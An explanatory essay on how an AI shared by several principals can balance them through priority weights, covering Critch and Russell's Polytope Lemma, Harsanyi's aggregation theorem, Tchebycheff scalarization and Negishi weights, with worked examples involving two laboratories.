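# Weighted-sum objectives and shifting priority weights for an AI that serves several principals

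## What does it mean for one AI to serve several principals by weights?

When several people, companies or governments share one AI system, the system needs a rule for when they want different things. One rule, from welfare economics, gives each party a number. The AI scores every course of action by how well it serves each party, multiplies each score by that party's number, adds up the results and picks the course with the highest total. The numbers are called *priority weights* (economists also call them welfare weights or Pareto weights), and the parties the AI acts for are its *principals*. For example, a couple who own a household robot together are two principals, as are two governments that jointly run a security system. Priority weights are unrelated to the "weights" of a neural network, which are the internal parameters that training adjusts.

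Much of the interest in applying this rule to AI comes from worry about an arms race. Two states that could each build a very powerful system alone might build rival systems, or they might build one and share it. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the mathematician Andrew Critch (2017) argues that this choice depends a good deal on how hard the bargaining is. A shared system has to strike compromises whenever the two states' wishes conflict. If the states cannot agree on those compromises beforehand, separate systems may look better to both, and if the talks are long and complicated, the states are more likely to abandon them. Whatever makes the bargain easier to state and more attractive to both sides should therefore make a race less likely. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, add that a race would leave each state less time to make its own system safe,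 and that everyone would lose as a result.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, argued in its announcement of the result, *New paper*, that rival developers already have strong reasons to cooperate if making advanced AI safe is as hard as it looks. The difference between an AI with one group's values and an AI with another's is small compared with the difference between either of them and an AI that nobody controls. But developers disagree about how hard safety is, and those who think it is easy will not find that reason compelling. A policy that each side prefers to racing gives them a different reason to cooperate.

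Several parties may also come to share control of an AI without a treaty. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, expect that once a powerful AI works well for one owner, outsiders will push for a share of control, and the original builders may quarrel over how to use it. They also imagine two competing teams that agree on which would probably win a race and then merge. The probable winner would get slightly more influence, so the teams would in effect be bargaining over weights.

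Rivals face other obstacles to sharing an AI besides the difficulty of agreeing on a policy. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project in which a group of democracies would jointly develop AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch for the project's data centres, and the encrypted model would be split among the founders, so that the United States could not take over the project once AGI exists. No choice of priority weights would prevent such a takeover. Critch and Krueger add that companies sharing control of an AI may run into antitrust law, and for good reason, since shared control can turn into collusion.

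The two leading AI powers are some way from sharing a system. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) covers the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, even as the two countries compete for supremacy in the technology. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", while China's own record of the meeting adds little detail. These limits apply to two separate systems, but Critch and Russell list some nearer and more modest prospects for sharing one: office software that a whole team controls, robots that answer to a family, and a security service that several companies or nations use together.

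### Two laboratories and one AI

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, own one AI and have to divide its working time. A gets a share x and B gets the remaining 1 − x. A's share is worth √x to A, and B's is worth √(1 − x) to B. A quarter of the time is therefore worth 0.5, all of it is worth 1, and each additional hour adds less than the one before.

A rule that turns outcomes into numbers in this way is a *utility function*. When the outcome is uncertain, we use *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If A and B tossed a coin for the whole of the AI's time, A's expected utility would be 0.5, the same as from a guaranteed quarter of the time. A guaranteed half would give A a utility of about 0.71, so A would much rather split the time evenly than toss a coin for it.

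The laboratories have to agree on a *policy*, a complete rule for what the AI does after every possible history of observations. Here the policy is just the number x, but a realistic one would also cover what happens to the schedule if, say, A's data centre burns down. A principal's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds when it agrees to the policy. For example, A might put the chance of such a fire at one in a thousand, and B at one in fifty.

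Some policies waste something. If the AI stands idle for a tenth of the day, the laboratories could give the idle time to A at no cost to B. A policy is *Pareto optimal* when no change of that kind is left, so that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In this example every division that uses all of the time qualifies. Write a = √x for A's utility and b = √(1 − x) for B's. Then

a² + b² = 1,

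and the possible pairs of utilities lie on a quarter circle that runs from (1, 0), where A has everything, to (0, 1), where B does. This curve is the *frontier*, the set of utility combinations that Pareto-optimal policies produce.

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, as the two ends of the arc show. Critch notes that a policy of serving one player and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. The policies they would agree to depend on their *disagreement point*, which is what each principal gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose each laboratory could build a lesser system of its own, worth 0.5 to it. Neither would then accept less than a quarter of the shared AI's time, so they would bargain over the part of the arc where both get at least that much. A third laboratory, C, would complicate the bargaining, because A and C might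 leave together and build a system without B. A group of principals who could act together like this is a *coalition*.

### What the weights do

Now give A the priority weight 0.6 and B the weight 0.4. The AI chooses x to make

0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x)

as large as possible. At the best x, moving a sliver of time from one laboratory to the other no longer raises the total, and a little calculus shows that this happens when √x / √(1 − x) = 0.6 / 0.4. Squaring both sides gives x / (1 − x) = 9/4, so A gets 9/13 of the time, or about 0.69. Equal weights would give each laboratory half, and as A's weight approaches 1 its share approaches the whole.

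The weights work like an exchange rate between the principals' utilities, not like shares of the AI's time. If A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.4, the AI will take one unit of utility from A whenever doing so gives B more than 1.5 units.

One might ask why the laboratories should bother with weights when they could write "A gets 9/13" into a contract. The trouble is that circumstances vary. Suppose B has a deadline every second week, and in those weeks time is worth twice as much to it as usual, 2√(1 − x). Under the fixed share, each laboratory collects a utility of about 1.66 over the two weeks. An AI with weights 0.7 and 0.3 would instead give A about 84 percent of the ordinary week and 58 percent of the deadline week. A then collects 1.68 and B 1.70, so both are better off than under the contract. Nor would anyone have to reopen the agreement when a new kind of week came along. Critch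 and Krueger make a similar observation about committees: an AI that can fill in what the committee's instructions leave open saves the members a much longer meeting. (That every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, whatever the utility functions, takes a proof of its own.)

Priority weights also differ from votes, the more familiar way to divide control. In the Forethought proposal, countries vote in proportion to their equity, and the United States holds 52 percent. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States decides those alone. If A had a priority weight of 0.52 against 0.48 for B, A would receive only 54 percent of the AI's time, because a small edge in weight moves the compromise slightly. Some decisions in the Forethought proposal need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. These include decisions about the AI's "alignment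 targets", the basic statement of what the system should aim at. If the members wanted priority weights, they would have to write them into the alignment targets, and they would then vote once on the weights instead of voting on each decision.

### A weight depends on the units of utility

So far A's utility has been √x. Suppose A restates it in units half as large, so that every number doubles and the function reads 2√x. Nothing about A has changed. It ranks every share as before, and it ranks every gamble as before too: the coin toss for all the time and the guaranteed quarter used to be worth 0.5 each, and now they are worth 1 each. But the AI with weights 0.6 and 0.4 now maximizes

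0.6 × 2√x + 0.4√(1 − x),

and the ratio that decides the split has gone from 0.6 : 0.4 to 1.2 : 0.4. A's share rises from 0.69 to 0.9. B is left with a tenth of the time and a utility of about 0.32, which is less than the 0.5 it could have had from its own system. A change of notation has turned an agreement that both laboratories would sign into one that B would refuse.

The laboratories can correct for this by changing the weights to 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B. The AI then gives A its 9/13 again, even though A now has the *smaller* weight. So a weight of 0.6 for A has no meaning until the utility scales are fixed, and we can't infer from it alone how well A will do or even which laboratory the AI favours. The zero point of a scale doesn't matter, because adding 5 to all of A's utilities adds the same amount to the total for every policy and so doesn't change the AI's choice.

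This restatement differs from B's deadline weeks, although both involve a factor of 2. In B's case the factor reflected a real difference in preference. B could show by its own choices that it would give up more than an hour in an ordinary week for an hour in a deadline week, and the AI was right to respond. When A doubles all of its numbers at once, none of A's choices between policies could reveal the change. A's choices can show how A trades one outcome against another, but not how much a unit of A's utility is worth relative to a unit of B's.

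The same problem arises whenever people add unlike scores. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) proposes judging an algorithm by a weighted sum of several measures of accuracy and fairness, and warns that the weights may need to offset differences in how the measures' ranges are defined to keep one measure from dominating another. The paper deliberately leaves the weights open to debate but insists that the overall score should be a linear combination. More generally, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that each of the most widely studied methods for combining expected-utility preferences amounts to adding utilities in some common unit, and that the methods differ only in the unit each implicitly chooses. On that account, a dispute over how to combine several principals' wishes is a dispute about units.

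A treaty that sets the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 but leaves engineers to fill in the utility functions later has not settled how the AI will balance the parties' interests. The parties have to fix the scales and the weights together. One way is to agree on a convention, for instance that each principal's worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. That would have prevented A's doubling, but it is a substantive choice, because it gives a principal with little at stake the same range as one whose survival is in question. Another way is to agree on the outcome first, by a standard that does not depend on units, and then calculate the weights that produce it. Two laboratories that have agreed on 9/13 can write the weights as 0.6 and 0.4, or as 3/7 and 4/7, depending on the units they use.

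Either way, somebody has to choose the AI's initial weights. Markets, formal theories of bargaining and the threat of a coalition walking out each offer an answer, and these answers sometimes differ. Whether the weights should then change as evidence comes in depends on the principals' priors. Fixed weights are enough if the principals share a prior. Otherwise, Critch and Russell show that a Pareto-optimal AI has to shift weight over time toward the principals whose predictions come true. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) later presented this result at one of the main machine-learning conferences, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. If A's data centre burns down, B gains influence over the shared AI for having distrusted the wiring, and each year without a fire moves a little influence back to A.

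## Why does every efficient policy maximize a weighted sum?

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximizes some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, a result they call the Polytope Lemma. Principals can therefore bargain over weights without excluding any efficient policy. The proof is geometric and depends on the AI's being able to choose at random.

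### From lotteries to weights

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot can give Alice everything, split the cake or give Bob everything, which produces the utility pairs (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30), with Alice's utility first.

The robot can also hold a lottery. Critch supposes that the AI draws a random number before it does anything else, uses the number to pick a policy, and then keeps to that policy for good. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake with probability one half and otherwise splits it, her expected utility is 25 and Bob's is 10. On a graph with Alice's utility across and Bob's upward, (25, 10) lies halfway between (30, 0) and (20, 20). In general, if the AI follows policy π with probability p and policy π′ otherwise, principal j expects

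p Eⱼ[π] + (1 − p) Eⱼ[π′],

so the lotteries between two policies fill in the straight line between their points.

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Lotteries therefore make the set of attainable utility pairs convex, whatever the utility functions are. If the AI makes a limited number of decisions, with limited possible actions and observations, it has only finitely many deterministic policies, and every other policy amounts to a lottery over them. The attainable set is then a polygon, or a polytope if there are more than two principals. In the cake example, its upper-right boundary runs from (0, 30) to (20, 20) and then to (30, 0).

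Now take any point P on the frontier. The pairs that both Alice and Bob would prefer to P fill the quadrant above it and to its right, and none of them is attainable, or P would not be efficient. So the attainable set and the quadrant are convex sets that do not overlap, and between two such sets there is always room for a straight line. This line has to pass through P, which is both an attainable point and the corner of the quadrant. It cannot slope upward, because it would then cut into the quadrant. Its equation must therefore be

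w₁x + w₂y = c,

where neither w₁ nor w₂ is negative, and we can scale the two so that they add up to 1. Every attainable pair lies on the line or below it. No policy has a weighted sum greater than c, and the policy at P has a weighted sum of exactly c, so w₁ and w₂ are the weights we were looking for. Mathematicians call the line a *supporting line*.

The slope of the line is −w₁/w₂. At (20, 20), a line with a slope of −1 touches the polygon without entering it, so equal weights select the even split. The frontier for laboratories A and B was a quarter circle, so the supporting line is the tangent. Where A has 9/13 of the time, the tangent's slope is −1.5, or −0.6/0.4, which corresponds to the same weights that calculus gave.

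Conversely, any policy that maximizes a weighted sum with both weights positive is efficient, because a policy that helped Alice or Bob without hurting the other would have a higher sum.

This argument works for utility functions of any form. Critch and Russell let a principal's utility depend on the whole history of the world, and do not require it to add up over time as rewards in machine learning usually do. Each principal's expected utility can also be calculated from that principal's own prior, though the AI's priority weights then shift over time.

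### Harsanyi's theorem

The Polytope Lemma concerns one efficient policy at a time. An AI may also have to rank inefficient options, for instance when the best plan falls through. An older theorem, from economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), covers the whole ranking.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the assumptions. Every individual ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires. So does a "social observer" who ranks them on the group's behalf, a role that a shared AI could fill. A Pareto condition connects the two: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if somebody prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the observer sides with that person. Finally, everyone uses the same probabilities, as people do at a roulette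 wheel but not at a horse race. It follows that the observer's utility W has the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utilities, b is a constant, and the weights a₁ to aₙ can all be positive.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this with an example in which fruit is divided between two people. Suppose Alice and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 for each of them. Alice is indifferent between an apple and an 80 percent chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so an apple is worth 0.8 to her. A strawberry is worth 0.5 to Bob by the same test. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Suppose the group values a banana for Alice and a coconut for Bob at 0.6, and the reverse at 0.4.

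An apple for Alice and a coconut for Bob is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the group. Bob gets a coconut in any case, so the Pareto condition requires the group to follow Alice's preferences, and she values an apple as much as an 80 percent chance of a banana. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Alice is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Alice and Bob could be offered either of two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each has an even chance of getting their favourite fruit either way, so neither cares which toss takes place, and the group can't care either. The second toss is worth the average of 0.48 and 0.2, which is 0.34, so the first must also be worth 0.34. Since a pair of coconuts is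 worth nothing, an apple for Alice with a strawberry for Bob must be worth 0.68, which is the weighted sum 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5.

An egalitarian might well object to the comparison of the coin tosses, because one toss always leaves Alice and Bob in similar positions and the other never does. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality of well-being for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. But if the principals themselves want equality, they can include that wish in their utility functions, and the condition then doesn't conflict with it.

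The fruit proof also assumes that any fruit for Alice can go with any fruit for Bob. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. Laboratories that share a fixed amount of computing time do not satisfy this assumption. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) sketch a proof that does not need it. Suppose there are four options, a, b, c and d, and everyone's utility for d equals their utility for a plus their utility for b minus their utility for c. Everyone is then indifferent between an even chance of a or b and an even chance of c or d. The group must be indifferent too, so its utility for d obeys the same equation. Applying this argument to every such option shows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

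The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Even knowing the group's ranking may not be enough to determine them. If Alice and Bob want exactly the same things, for example, any division of weight between them produces the same ranking. In 1955 Harsanyi used only the indifference half of the Pareto condition, which by itself allows some weights to be negative. Peitler and Schlag add axioms, including one that treats all individuals alike, and derive equal weights when each person's utility is scaled from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best.

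A real AI will probably respect its principals' unanimous wishes only most of the time, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition still produce something close to a weighted sum. Disagreement about probabilities is a bigger problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to combining an AI's objectives, notes that the theorem fails when each party uses its own subjective probabilities.

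### Does the weighted sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed his theorem justified utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, calling the result "only linearity" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). The theorem's utilities come from people's attitudes to gambles, and Sen saw no reason why they should also measure how well anyone's life is going.

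Summing utilities can rank outcomes differently from summing well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a person whose utility is the square root of their well-being. Two such people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other none, total utility is about 3.2. A utilitarian would be indifferent, since total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher for the equal outcome.

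The economist John Weymark developed the objection. We don't have to represent preferences as expected utilities. If we cube Alice's expected utility for every lottery, the new numbers rank the lotteries exactly as the old ones did, but the group's utility is no longer a weighted sum of the members' numbers. On this view, Harsanyi's result is a representation theorem. It describes how we can write a group's preferences, not what makes an outcome good.

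Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale until expected utility theory supplied one. In an analogy of hers that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report, anyone can tell which of two boxes in a warehouse is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to side length or volume. If "well-being" was similarly vague, then Harsanyi chose a reasonable scale for it and did not confuse it with something else. Greaves calls the criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she accepts the separate complaint that Harsanyi justified weighted sums but not the equal weights of ordinary utilitarianism.

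Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap with a proof. They start with a utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, the well-being numbers must then also be expected-utility numbers, and anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. But the proof depends mainly on the assumption about lotteries, which is false in the cases that trouble Sen, where people's utility is the square root of their well-being.

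The dispute continues. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but he still found the reply based on that feature inadequate on normative grounds. Mongin and Pivato think the critics have shown only that utility might differ from well-being, but have sometimes argued as if they had shown that it does. Two states negotiating over an AI don't need to settle this, because they want a Pareto-optimal policy, and the supporting-line argument gives them weights for one whether or not utility measures well-being. The dispute would matter more if one state claimed that the AI's policy was good for the world because its weighted sum was high.

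### Weights of zero

Suppose an AI gives laboratory A a weight of 1 and laboratory B a weight of 0, and can choose between two policies that are each worth 10 to A. One is worth 3 to B and the other 0. Both maximize the weighted sum, so the AI may choose the policy that leaves B with nothing. No policy is better than that one for both laboratories, but the other is better for B and no worse for A, so the pair (10, 0) is only *weakly* Pareto optimal.

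Whether the lemma is true therefore depends on the definition of Pareto optimality. Critch's 2017 paper counts a policy as Pareto optimal if no alternative makes every player better off. The pair (10, 0) meets this weak condition, and the lemma is exactly right under it. Critch and Russell use the usual, stronger condition, which (10, 0) fails, but they still allow weights of zero, so their lemma as worded counts wasteful policies like this one as Pareto optimal.

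The laboratories could fix this by requiring positive weights. When the attainable set is a polygon, this would exclude no fully Pareto-optimal policy, because each one maximizes some sum in which all the weights are positive. On the quarter circle, it would exclude the endpoint where A has all of the time, because the supporting line there is vertical and only a weight of 1 for A and 0 for B selects that point. In such a case the laboratories can keep the zero weight and instruct the AI to break ties in B's favour.

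### When one set of weights fits many policies

In the cake example, if Alice has a weight of 1/3 and Bob has a weight of 2/3, an even split scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake also scores 2/3 × 30 = 20. The supporting line now lies along the entire edge from (0, 30) to (20, 20), so the robot may pick any lottery on that edge. The weights therefore don't determine whether Alice ends up with half the cake or none of it.

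Small changes in weight near this value have large effects. With a weight of 0.33 Alice gets nothing, and with 0.34 she gets half the cake. Her share then stays at half until her weight reaches 2/3, so raising it from 0.35 to 0.65 would gain her nothing.

The problem is worst when principals can pass utility to each other at a fixed rate. Suppose two firms care only about money, and their AI will earn 100 for them to divide. The frontier is the straight line x + y = 100. With equal weights, every division ties, and with unequal weights, one firm gets everything, so no choice of weights selects only a division of 60 to 40. These firms have to write the division into their agreement. On a curved frontier like the quarter circle, each set of weights selects exactly one point.

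### When the AI cannot choose at random

Suppose there are three options, worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) to A and B, and lotteries are not allowed. The compromise (4, 4) is Pareto optimal, since either alternative would be worse for one of them. But it doesn't maximize the weighted sum for any choice of weights. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the three options score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w), and the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is always at least 5.

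A coin toss between the extremes gives the laboratories expected utilities of (5, 5), which is better for both than the compromise's (4, 4). So once the AI can toss a coin, the compromise is no longer efficient, and no weighted sum should select it. Neither laboratory can object that the toss is too risky, because the utility numbers already include its attitude to risk. But it might not trust the coin, or might expect the loser to break the agreement. If the choice comes up every week and the laboratories' utilities add up over time, they can take turns and average (5, 5) without a coin.

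Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who train AI systems on several kinds of reward at once, call the weighted sum *linear scalarization*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as by far the most popular way of reducing several objectives to one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the *Pareto front*, which contains all the efficient policies, from the *convex hull*, which contains those that maximize a weighted sum for some choice of weights. In the three-option example, (4, 4) is on the front but not the hull. If policies may choose at random, the two sets are the same, as *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states. Designers can then compute the policies at the corners of the hull and build the rest by lottery among them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021)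 adds that this is enough even for a user whose preferences are not a weighted sum, so long as the user always wants more of each objective.

Systems that have to avoid chance can use another rule, *Tchebycheff scalarization* (also spelled Chebyshev). The designer sets an ideal value for each objective, multiplies each objective's shortfall from its ideal by a weight, and chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of 10 for each laboratory and equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for (4, 4) and 5 for each extreme, so the rule selects the compromise that no weighted sum could reach. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) tests the method on a version of a standard problem, a search for undersea treasure, whose front bends inward as the three-option example does. The ideal values were not known in advance,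 so the program used the best value found so far for each objective plus a margin of 0.5. It recovered policies from the inward part of the front.

The method makes training harder. Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Bellman equation, which values a decision by adding the immediate reward to the value of everything that follows. A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the equation still applies. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) points out that rewards combined by rules such as Tchebycheff's don't add up this way, and it uses weighted sums for its robots.

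Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, nevertheless prefer the Tchebycheff rule even when the AI may choose at random, because it gives designers better control over the result. They recast the rule as a problem that an AI can solve by trial and error, and prove that the number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the error the designer will accept. In the cake example, the weighted sum left Alice with anything from nothing to half the cake when her weight was 1/3. If both ideals are 30, the Tchebycheff rule has one answer at that weight, which is to split the cake with probability 3/4 and otherwise give it all to Bob, for expected utilities of 15 and 22.5. If her weight falls to 0.2, her expected utility falls to 10, whereas under the weighted sum it would fall to zero. Both Tchebycheff outcomes lie on the edge from (0, 30) to (20, 20), so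 both also maximize a weighted sum with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. When lotteries are available, the Tchebycheff rule reaches no outcome that a weighted sum could not, but it picks a single outcome where the weighted sum leaves a tie.

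## What weights would make an AI reproduce the outcome of a market?

Principals who own different things can trade them, and if they would be content with the outcome, they can use it to set the AI's weights. They first work out what each of them would have after trading, which doesn't depend on the units used to measure anyone's utility. Then they look for the weights at which the AI would produce the same result.

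Economists describe ideal trade as a *competitive equilibrium*, which consists of a price for every good and a bundle of goods for every trader. Each trader has the best bundle it can afford, and demand for each good equals supply. Under standard conditions this outcome is efficient, so some set of weights should produce it. Takashi Negishi identified these weights in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960). Each trader's weight is the inverse of its *marginal utility of income*, the utility it would get from one more unit of money, so traders who gain less from another dollar get larger weights. If all traders have the same utility function, and each dollar adds less utility than the one before, richer traders get larger weights.

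### Comparing a planner with a market

Write pⱼ for the price of good j and xᵢⱼ for the amount of it that trader i buys. Trader i can spend as much as its possessions are worth at these prices. When it has spent this income as well as it can, the last dollar adds the same utility whichever good it goes on. Call that amount μᵢ, which is the trader's marginal utility of income. Then, for every good that the trader buys,

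∂Uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = μᵢ pⱼ.

Now imagine a planner who ignores prices and incomes, and simply hands out the available goods to maximize the weighted sum w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. The planner moves each good around until the last bit of it adds the same weighted utility wherever it goes. Call this common value qⱼ:

wᵢ ∂Uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = qⱼ.

Dividing by the weight gives ∂Uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = qⱼ/wᵢ. This matches the trader's condition if qⱼ = pⱼ and wᵢ = 1/μᵢ, so a planner with these weights has no reason to change the market outcome. Negishi assumes that utility functions are concave, meaning that extra consumption never adds more utility than earlier consumption did, and that firms don't have increasing returns to scale. Under these assumptions, the two conditions guarantee a maximum.

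These weights also adjust when a principal's utility is measured in different units. If A doubles all its utility numbers, its marginal utility of income doubles too, so its weight halves and the outcome stays the same.

The formula is circular, because nobody knows the marginal utilities of income until they know the equilibrium. Negishi therefore started from the weights and worked toward the equilibrium. One can start with any weights, let the planner hand out the goods, and treat the values qⱼ as prices. At those prices, some traders will probably have received more than their possessions are worth, and others less. One then lowers the weights of the first group, raises those of the second, and repeats the process until every budget balances.

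Negishi wanted to prove that an equilibrium exists. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set of weights stays the same under this adjustment. At those weights, the traders are all over budget, all under, or all exactly on it. The planner hands out only what the traders own between them, so they can't all be over or all be under, and every budget must balance. The theorem doesn't show that the step-by-step search will reach these weights, or that only one such set exists.

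The weights also don't always single out the market's outcome. Two firms that care only about money each have a marginal utility of income of 1, so they get equal weights, and every way of dividing their total earnings gives the same weighted sum.

### An example with two laboratories

Suppose laboratory A owns a cluster of chips and laboratory B owns a power plant. Each has one unit of its good, and neither good is any use without the other. If x₁ is a laboratory's share of the chips and x₂ its share of the electricity, their utilities are

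A: ½ ln x₁ + ½ ln x₂

B: ¼ ln x₁ + ¾ ln x₂.

A trader with this kind of utility function spends a fixed fraction of its income on each good. Trader A spends half on chips and half on electricity, while Trader B spends a quarter on chips and three quarters on electricity.

Let electricity cost 1 and chips cost p, so that A's income is p and B's is 1. A spends p/2 on chips, which buys half a unit at any price. B spends 1/4 on chips, which buys 1/(4p). Together they must use one unit:

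1/2 + 1/(4p) = 1,

so p = 1/2. Chips cost half as much as electricity, and the incomes are 0.5 and 1. A keeps half of its chips and sells the rest for a quarter of the electricity.

With these utility functions, the marginal utility of income is 1 divided by income, so it is 2 for A and 1 for B. Their inverses are 0.5 and 1, or 1/3 and 2/3 when scaled to add up to one.

We can check that a planner with these weights reproduces the market's allocation. With logarithmic utilities, the planner divides each good in proportion to each laboratory's weight times its coefficient for that good. For chips, the products are 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for A and 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 for B, so each laboratory gets half. For electricity, they are 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for A and 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 for B, so A gets a quarter.

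The search for the weights also works well here. With equal weights, the planner would give A two thirds of the chips and two fifths of the electricity. The planner's prices, scaled to add up to one, would be 3/8 for chips and 5/8 for electricity. A's bundle would cost 1/2, but the chips it owns would be worth only 3/8. If we cut A's weight to 3/8 and repeat the calculation, the weight falls to 0.344, then 0.336, and settles at 1/3.

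A owns one of the two goods but has only a third of the weight, because B wants electricity much more than chips. If B valued the two goods equally, as A does, the goods would have equal prices and A and B would have equal weights. A principal's Negishi weight therefore depends on what the other principals want as well as on what it owns.

### What the AI would do

An AI with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would send half the chips and a quarter of the electricity to A's projects and the rest to B's. The laboratories would get the gains from trade without setting a price. Real trade might do worse, since two laboratories are hardly a competitive market. B is the only seller of electricity and could hold some back to push up the price. The AI can calculate the allocation that would result if neither laboratory did this, but it needs to know both utility functions, whereas in a market each laboratory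 needs to know only its own.

Negishi weights also preserve the existing distribution of wealth, since each principal receives goods worth exactly as much as the ones it brought. Equal weights would give A more chips and more electricity than trade would, which amounts to a gift that B might agree to but would have no commercial reason to make. With Negishi weights, no principal does worse than it would by keeping its own property, because traders can always afford what they already own. No group could make all its members better off by trading only among themselves, either (a later section gives the proof).

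Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2018), in *Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems*, choose weights another way. They start with three axioms about how much a bundle of goods contributes to welfare, then look for weights at which each person's contribution to social welfare is proportional to what the final allocation contributes to that person's own welfare. In the standard model of a competitive economy, these are again the Negishi weights.

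The example assumes that the laboratories agree about the facts. Traders who disagree also bet against each other, and those with mistaken beliefs may lose their wealth and therefore their weight.

### Why climate models use Negishi weights

Economists have used these weights since the 1990s to study climate policy, where the principals are regions of the world and the planner is a computer program. An *integrated assessment model* joins a model of economic growth to a model of the climate and searches for the emission cuts that maximize welfare. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) introduced a model of this kind called RICE, which divided the world into ten regions.

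If a model like this adds up everyone's utility with equal weights, an extra dollar adds more to the total in a poor region than in a rich one. A planner free to move money would shift it from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal, and the search for a climate policy would turn into a plan for worldwide redistribution. Nordhaus and Yang instead chose weights that reproduced the world economy as it was. They described this as the starting point for any policy that governments might actually adopt, not as a defence of the existing distribution of income.

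Nordhaus and Yang began with one constant weight per region, as in Negishi's theorem, but this produced unrealistically large capital flows between regions. When they capped these flows, the price of a carbon permit differed between regions. To make it equal again, they recalculated the weights for every period, setting each region's weight to the inverse of its marginal utility of consumption in that period.

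As Lang (2024) reports in *Welfare-Maximizing Climate Policy and the Role of Climate Finance*, the economists Francis Dennig and Johannes Emmerling showed that weights which change from period to period distort the regions' saving. A region's weight rises as it grows richer, so the planner no longer trades off the region's present and future at the rate the region would choose. Dennig and Emmerling want modellers to drop these weights and accept unequal carbon prices if capital can't move freely. A constant weight for each region avoids this distortion because it affects only the division between regions. An AI that kept resetting its weights to match each principal's current wealth would have the same fault as the later version of RICE.

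### The objection from inequality

In *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, the economist Elizabeth Stanton (2010) objects that Negishi weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions. Models that use them recommend policies that would be best only if redistribution were impossible, and most people who use the results have never heard of the weights. She also finds it inconsistent that the models count a dollar as worth less to future generations, partly because those generations will probably be richer, but count it as worth the same in rich and poor regions.

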